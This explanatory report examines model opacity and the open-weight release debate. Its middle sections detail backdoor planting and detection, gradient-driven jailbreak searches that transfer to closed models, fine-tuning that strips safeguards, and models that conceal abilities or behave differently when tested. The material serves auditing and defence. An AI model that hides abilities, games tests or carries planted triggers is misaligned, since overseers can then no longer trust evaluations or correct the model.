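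John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, similarly told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models that inspecting millions or billions of weights "will not tell me anything" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He would rather know whether the training data resembles the situations in which people will use the model, because a mismatch can cause bias.

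A compiled program seems a closer comparison. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into machine instructions that are hard for people to read. Someone who has only the compiled version can still run it, watch its memory and alter it, much as they can with weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare auditors who can't see the weights at all to people who evaluate software without reading or changing its source code.

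Even a compiled program is easier to understand than a language model. Each machine instruction has a documented meaning, and somebody designed the program, so a reverse engineer can expect to find parts with definite jobs, such as a password check. Nobody designed the computation inside a language model, so there is no source code to recover. The training code and data come closest, but reading them doesn't reveal what the model learned. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts language models with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it, because they had put each one there for a reason.

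### Whether many eyes help

The programmer Eric Raymond popularised the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people examine a program, any fault will be obvious to somebody. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, likewise told the Lords inquiry that openness lets many people examine a technology, test it in different settings and supply fixes.

When many people use a model for different purposes, they will run into failures that its developer never thought to test for, though this is also true of a closed chatbot with millions of users. Access to the weights should help most in tracing a failure to its cause, but few people have the skills to do this, and even they often get only a partial answer.

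Repairs are harder too. Developers usually fix a failure by training the model on examples of it, but Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place or introduce new ones. A corrected version also doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, told the Communications and Digital Committee that people were still using open facial-recognition models that nobody had fixed, even though researchers had shown them to be biased by race, gender and age.

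The saying fails most clearly for faults that somebody has hidden. Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible sequences, so if a million people each tried 1,000 at random, the chance that anybody would hit the right one is about 1 in 125,000. In ordinary source code, one careful reviewer could notice a check for a secret password. Outsiders with a model's weights can do better than guessing, but only with special methods.

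### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter as part of its campaign against AI regulation. The letter mentioned the worry that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow, and claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without naming the advancements. Its signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research. The firm made the same claim in its written evidence to the Lords inquiry.

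On December 6, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he describes open source as software's version of peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line for flaws. He then writes that advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem" of unexplainable models. His argument depended on this claim, because people can't check a model line by line if they can't understand it.

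The claim was false. That same year, Anthropic's researchers still found most neurons in a one-layer model unreadable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, also quotes Nanda calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work.

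Carmack later called the statement "clearly incorrect", but said that he hadn't proofread the letter and had little interest in the question. Casado also admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true, but Lovely found the claim still pinned to his Twitter timeline several months later. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of advanced AI, reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. The site's writers strongly disagree with Andreessen Horowitz about regulation, but Casado's statement to the Senate forum is public and plainly worded.

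The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded the Lords. The House of Lords' final report (2024) cites the firm's evidence on competition and the influence of large companies over regulation, but still lists the difficulty of interpreting "black-box processes" among the problems of language models. Andreessen Horowitz also signed the 2026 letter on open weights, which makes a more defensible argument. According to that letter, outsiders can examine how open models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They can do this without being able to explain the weights.

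### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues describe which investigations are possible at each level of access. The table simplifies their scheme and adds what each level leaves out.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask test questions, write jailbreaks, run automated searches based on the replies | Failures too rare to appear in the tests |
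| Output probabilities | Measure how close the model is to giving an answer, and use this to guide a search | The internal computation |
| Weights | Calculate gradients, train probes, intervene on activations, trace circuits, fine-tune | Where in the training data a behaviour came from |
| Weights and training data | Trace behaviours to examples, look for harmful or planted data | Certainty about what the model learned from the data |

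Text-only testing has the advantage of covering a company's whole product, including any filters and instructions that don't come with the downloaded weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about how the system behaves in use. Its claim that such results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

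Output probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who sees only text would need 10,000 samples on average to observe this once, but an auditor with the probabilities can read 0.0001 from a single run and can see from one more run whether rewording the request raises the figure to 0.001.

With the weights, the auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would affect the output. Gradients can guide a search for harmful prompts. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. Open weights can therefore help outsiders find flaws in models whose weights they don't have.

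Fine-tuning a model shows what it could do after someone modifies it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found that training on a small number of harmful examples could remove nearly all of a model's safety measures. An auditor who tests only whether the original model refuses requests would miss this risk, which matters a great deal when anyone can alter the weights.

Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have little to base such flattery on. This would be stronger evidence than unbiased replies. But a capable model will usually represent a user's stated politics because it has read them, whether or not it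 flatters anyone, so the test usually can't reassure an auditor.

None of these techniques strictly requires a public release. A company could let auditors run any computation they like on its servers without letting them copy the weights, and according to Casper and colleagues, this would allow every technique in the third row of the table. But the company would choose the auditors. With downloadable weights, researchers no company would invite can do the same work and publish the results.

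Researchers can learn things from training data that they can't learn from weights. Audits of widely used datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Anthropic's explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies also depended on a search of the training data, because the evidence from inside the model only suggested where to look. Many developers of open-weight models don't release their data, so outsiders often can't do this kind of search.

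### Findings that needed open weights

Outsiders couldn't have made many of this field's discoveries through a chat window. For example, researchers needed weights they could replace with random numbers to show that sparse autoencoders find well-labelled features even in random networks.

In 2024, many chatbots answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce had collected the kinds of text that most strongly activated each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and used another model to summarise them. When Llama made the mistake, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing the neurons for dates and Bible verses made the model answer correctly.

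Someone reading only the text might have guessed this explanation but couldn't have confirmed it in the same way. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration as the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also said that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained SAEs on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, unlike somebody who downloads an unfamiliar model.

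### Whether a model hides a planted behaviour

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word. Whoever trains a model can add one before releasing it, and an outsider can sometimes add one by getting poisoned examples into the training data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For certain learning methods, this holds even if the tester has full access to the weights and training data. No scanner can therefore be guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model, though real attackers may use backdoors that are much easier to find.

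Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that data poisoning, a common kind of attack, can't achieve such secrecy when the attacker conveys the trigger rule only by pairing some training inputs with the bad response and others with a normal one. The model then has to learn the rule from these examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

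This helps someone less if they have only the weights, because the weights don't come with examples of the trigger. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as a dishonest publisher could. It concerns working out the full trigger rule, which may be harder than detecting a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes the best-known practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner samples text from a model without a specific prompt, on the theory that a backdoored model has memorised its poisoned training examples and may reproduce the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the tests, which used models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and wrongly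 flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have a more than 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If the same scanner were run on 1,000 clean models from a public website, it would raise about 200 false alarms.

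The scanner is also likely to have trouble with triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Researchers sampled 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They tested only the sampling step, so the result doesn't measure the error rate of Microsoft's complete scanner, but the later steps are unlikely to find a trigger that doesn't appear in the samples.

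Another approach compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for changes that stand out from those in clean fine-tuned models. The original version detected every backdoor in the study, but in a further test it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

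Scores for backdoored versions of SmolLM2, the small model used to develop the method, were at least 2.2 times the threshold for raising an alarm. The margin was narrower for Qwen, where the lowest score was 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold was based on a single clean model. The method also requires the original weights and some clean models for comparison, which an outsider may not have.

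Some backdoor detection is possible without weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two text-only methods on six fine-tuned models. One method feeds each reply back to the model as the next prompt, and the other repeats the same prompt.

| Method | Rounds that found a trigger | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding replies back | 2.16% | 2 in 1,185 rounds (0.17%) |
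| Repeating the prompt | 0.83% | 0 in 1,200 rounds |

A low success rate per round can be enough if an auditor runs hundreds of rounds, but the averages hide large differences between models. Neither method found anything on one of the six models. On Llama 3.2, feeding replies back found one trigger in 190 rounds and raised two false alarms in 193 rounds on the clean version, so an auditor couldn't have told the two versions apart by counting alarms.

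An outsider checking a downloaded model may not know whether there is anything to find. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for this situation. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trusted copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger. The defender therefore cannot use the method that compares fine-tuned weights with clean ones. Someone who downloads a model from an unfamiliar publisher is in a similar position. The task is still easier than the auditing game in which UK AISI's investigators misclassified most of the models, because the harmless models in that game had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators.

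Noticing a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on models that researchers had trained to turn harmful after a trigger. Linear probes predicted the harmful behavior with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples contained nothing about the trigger. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use such a probe as a monitor. But a probe that works well on those models might miss a backdoor built to evade it.

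Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors without finding them first. One method trains a model to behave well even while an adversary alters its activations. In tests, this improved removal even though the training didn't use the trigger. The researchers could check this because they could test whether the trigger still worked. Someone who has only the weights can apply the same training but has no direct way to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

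## Arguments from opacity for and against releasing weights

Both sides in the dispute over open weights appeal to opacity, the lack of a human-readable account of why a model behaves as it does. For example, people who download a model can search it for planted behaviour but can't confirm that there is none, and often its developer can't either. Some argue that developers should keep the weights of capable models private until somebody understands the models, while others argue that this lack of understanding is why outsiders need the weights.

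### The argument for caution

The cautious argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can list everything that an opaque model is able to do.
2. An ability missing from the list may be dangerous.
3. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back.
4. An irreversible step that could cause great harm requires strong evidence of safety.
5. The evidence available today isn't strong enough.

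The conclusion is that developers shouldn't yet release the weights of such models.

There is good evidence that nobody can list all of a model's abilities. In UK AISI's auditing game, two models concealed their abilities until fine-tuning on a single correct answer revealed them. Users also add abilities after release by fine-tuning a model, connecting it to tools or finding better prompts, so a complete record of its behavior in testing wouldn't cover what people could later make it do. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warns that without substantial progress on rules for release, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

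Few people dispute that release is irreversible. The industry letter NVIDIA published in defence of open weights concedes that developers lose control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, adds that users can bypass built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance a model has a dangerous ability that testing missed, and that criminals would use it to cause 10 units of harm a month. If the model is closed, the developer notices after a month and blocks the misuse, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If the weights are public, the misuse might continue for two years, until defences catch up. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 10 × 24 = 4.8, so openness would have to bring extra benefits worth at least 4.6 to offset the difference.

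The demand for strong evidence is harder to defend, because as stated it would also block the release of weak models. GPT-2 is opaque and nobody can list everything it can do, but its weights have been public since 2019 and it is far too weak to be a serious threat. The argument also needs the premise that the model is capable enough for its unlisted abilities to be dangerous. Researchers can often test whether a model is that capable without explaining how it works.

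### What behavioural tests can rule out

To estimate the upper limit of what a model can do, evaluators have to treat it as an attacker would. They train away its refusals, connect it to useful tools and see how far it gets with a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network. If it fails at much easier versions of the task, they can conclude that it probably can't do the full one, even if they don't understand how it works internally.

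This is easier than showing that a model will never misbehave on its own, where even very rare failures can matter. An attacker can use an ability only if they can afford to. Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts, at $1 per attempt. An attacker who can check each attempt automatically will pay about $1,000 on average. Evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success, so they have to spend about $3,000, three times the attacker's expected cost.

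The result covers only the dangers that the evaluators thought to test. Attackers will also have years to work on the weights, and may find methods that the evaluators didn't know about. A model that falls just short of a dangerous threshold today could cross it later with better tools, so the tests are most convincing when a model falls far short.

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that people should test whether open models pose more risk instead of deciding in advance. He wants mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Opacity is a bigger problem for the alignment tests than for the other two, because alignment tests have to establish what a model tends to do, not just what it can do.

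### Added risk and the gap between open and closed models

Another reply to the cautious argument is that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds beyond what existing technology already poses. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, took this approach in its 2024 report on open models. It compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology, and called the difference marginal risk.

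Suppose that in the earlier example, another developer releases weights with the same dangerous ability three months later. If the first developer keeps its model closed, criminals can misuse it for the first month, are blocked for the next two, and then use the other model for the remaining 21. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10 × 22 = 4.4, only 0.4 less than if the first developer had released its weights.

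This reasoning is sound for one developer but can produce a bad outcome when several follow it. Each can say that its own release adds little because another developer will release weights anyway, though they could prevent far more harm if they all waited. Each release also increases what is "already available" when the next developer decides.

How much a release adds depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated this gap from benchmark scores. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give separate estimates for cybersecurity.

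| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models were catching up. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its slightly larger figure for October doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

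The gap gives some warning of what open models will be able to do. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, people have perhaps three to seven months before they should expect it in a model that anyone can download. That could be enough time to fix a web browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital.

These figures understate the added risk because they compare abilities and leave out safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the non-profit SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the evaluation's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Closed models have stronger safeguards, though people still find ways around them. In 2024, NTIA's *Public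 Safety* reported that little was known about how well different safeguards work, and that closed models' safeguards might turn out to add significant protection.

### The argument for release

The argument for release has three premises:

1. People make models less opaque by studying them.
2. To study a model's internals, they need access to its weights.
3. Closed models are just as opaque, and their developers answer to fewer people.

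On this view, developers should release the weights because keeping them private makes models no easier to understand and reduces the number of people who can find out what is wrong with them. The industry letter makes a similar case, warning that closed models can be breached, be misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

Studying a model makes it less opaque, but slowly. Outside researchers' experiments on Google DeepMind's open Gemma models corrected some beliefs about interpretability tools, but didn't produce a list of what Gemma can do. People can misuse a dangerous model on the day it is released, while researchers may need years to understand it.

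Interpretability researchers don't always need the most capable model. They can develop a method on an older model, although they then have to test whether it works on newer ones. This supports releasing weights after a delay, once other open models have similar abilities and the release adds little risk. It is a weaker argument for releasing the most capable model immediately.

Closed models are as hard to interpret as open ones, but their developers can see how people use them. Anthropic could search its records for the 2026 incidents, but nobody has such records for a model that people run on their own computers. Releasing the weights lets outsiders learn more about a model's internals but makes it harder for anyone to learn what the model is doing in the world.

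The developer of a closed model can also patch it for all users at once, or withdraw it. This protection works only if the developer controls access to the model. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos during its most limited private test, and that people still jailbreak commercial services. He considers the claim that only open models are insecure "very overblown". But a company can cut off any unauthorised use of its service that it discovers, whereas nobody can cut off the use of downloaded weights.

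The argument for release also depends on who benefits most from access. According to the industry letter, defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

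Attackers can have a time advantage in software too. When developers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a later model from Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they still have to get the fix to millions of computers. Firefox's developers could reduce the attackers' advantage by shipping updates sooner.

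### Supervised access

A company could give approved researchers supervised access to a closed model, letting them experiment on it on the company's own servers. This option weakens the argument for release, because researchers can access the weights without the company making them public.

It is hard to give researchers everything they might ask for without giving away the model. Suppose a matrix $W$ in one layer turns a vector $x$ into $y = Wx$, and each $x$ has 4,096 numbers. A researcher who obtains 4,096 independent input vectors and their outputs can put them side by side as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and calculate

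$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

Unrestricted access to activations would let somebody copy the model matrix by matrix, because a few thousand tokens of text could supply enough vectors to do so. To prevent this, the company would have to limit what leaves its servers, for example by letting researchers export a probe's accuracy but not the activations they trained it on.

Supervised access would still allow many of the experiments that interpretability researchers do. The greater loss is independence, because the company chooses the researchers and can limit what they publish. With an open model, other people can also repeat the work years later. Supervised access might therefore provide most of the benefit of open weights for auditing one important model, but much less for checking whether the field's methods work.

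It also doesn't provide the other benefits of open weights. The industry letter emphasises lower prices, competition and customers' control of their own data, which matter even to businesses that don't want to read activations. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. These arguments don't depend on anyone learning anything from the weights.

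### If models were fully understood

If interpretability succeeded completely, and researchers could predict what any model would do in any situation, some premises on each side would fail but others would be unaffected.

| Premise | Would it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list what a model is able to do | No |
| A model may have a backdoor or aim that nobody has found | No |
| Developers can't recall released weights | Yes |
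| Users can remove a model's safeguards | Probably |
| Some people would use a model to cause harm | Yes |
| Outsiders need the weights to learn how a model works | Only to check the developer's account |
| A few companies control the closed models | Yes |

Deliberate misuse is the clearest example of a risk that doesn't depend on opacity. A model that can design dangerous viruses would be dangerous to give to someone who wanted such a virus, even if everyone knew exactly how the model designed them. Opacity matters more when the worry is what the model will do by itself, because a hidden aim is dangerous only while nobody knows about it or how to remove it.

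Better understanding of a model could still reduce misuse if it let developers remove a dangerous ability before release without damaging the rest of the model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But better understanding could also help attackers find and disable a safeguard, or restore an ability the developer had only suppressed.

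Governments can make rules about misuse without waiting for interpretability, because they can base those rules on what a model helps people do in tests. Rules about hidden aims are harder to write, because tests can't yet show that a model has none.

### Official policy up to 2025

The NTIA report concluded that the US government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence of risks and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. According to a summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government should monitor, among other things, how long open models take to match closed ones. On this approach, the government acts when it has evidence of danger, and opacity alone isn't a reason to restrict a model.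 But if an ability appears only after release, a restriction based on that evidence can't undo the release.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post critical of the rule, quotes the department's explanation that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, which directly applies the idea of added risk. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

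The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models but left the decision to them. A separate part of the plan acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and treated this mainly as an obstacle to using them in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. It recommended more interpretability research and did not treat opacity as a reason to withhold weights.

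Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that many regulatory frameworks don't yet distinguish between open-weight and proprietary models. The EU AI Act does, and it exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation it requires from others. To qualify, developers must let people use, modify and share the model freely, and publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

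The Act's preamble describes models that meet these conditions as highly transparent. They are transparent in that anyone can obtain the weights, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict from the weights what the model will do. The preamble does acknowledge that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so the summary of that data remains compulsory.

The exemption from documentation doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. According to the preamble, some of these measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

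### The 2026 proposals and the objections

By July 2026, according to Lambert, White House officials were discussing a new executive order on open models. He thought it would probably cover only Chinese models and government use at first, but he expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay open models that were clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

The industry letter on open weights appeared on July 24. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't signed. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post in favour of open weights.

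Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect Anthropic and its rivals from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Masnick was unconvinced, and in his headline he accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Lambert had already accused the company of seeking commercial protection through its campaign against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

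Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its competitors, and many of the letter's signatories have one in cheap models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

Congress has since concentrated on the most capable models, whether open or closed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three House and Senate bills that would also let the government block dangerous models, but without overriding stronger state laws. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the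 Commerce Secretary block a release.

Under these bills, the effect of opacity depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, an undiscovered ability won't stop its release. If developers must show that a model is safe, regulators will have to accept less than a full explanation, because nobody can provide one for any capable model, open or closed.

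The SAFE AI Act would also give the government emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes them as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but doesn't mention open weights. An emergency order could shut down a closed model or prevent a planned release. Once the weights were public, an order could stop American companies from hosting the model but couldn't delete private copies.

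Timing is another difficulty. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay about three months behind the best closed ones, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best more than a year before those measures apply.

Some objections concern law and enforcement. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

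The most serious practical objection is that an American rule can't stop people from downloading a model published elsewhere. Lambert argues that only a global agreement could limit open models, and that the world isn't close to one. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work, but thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its own interest.

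China may also restrict releases for its own reasons. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes Beijing's draft export controls as a possible shift in its long-standing support for open weights. Raschka's three-month estimate is for a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. He puts the best American open model about six months behind the best closed ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the gap between open and closed models could roughly double, and releasing a more capable American model would add more risk than it does now.
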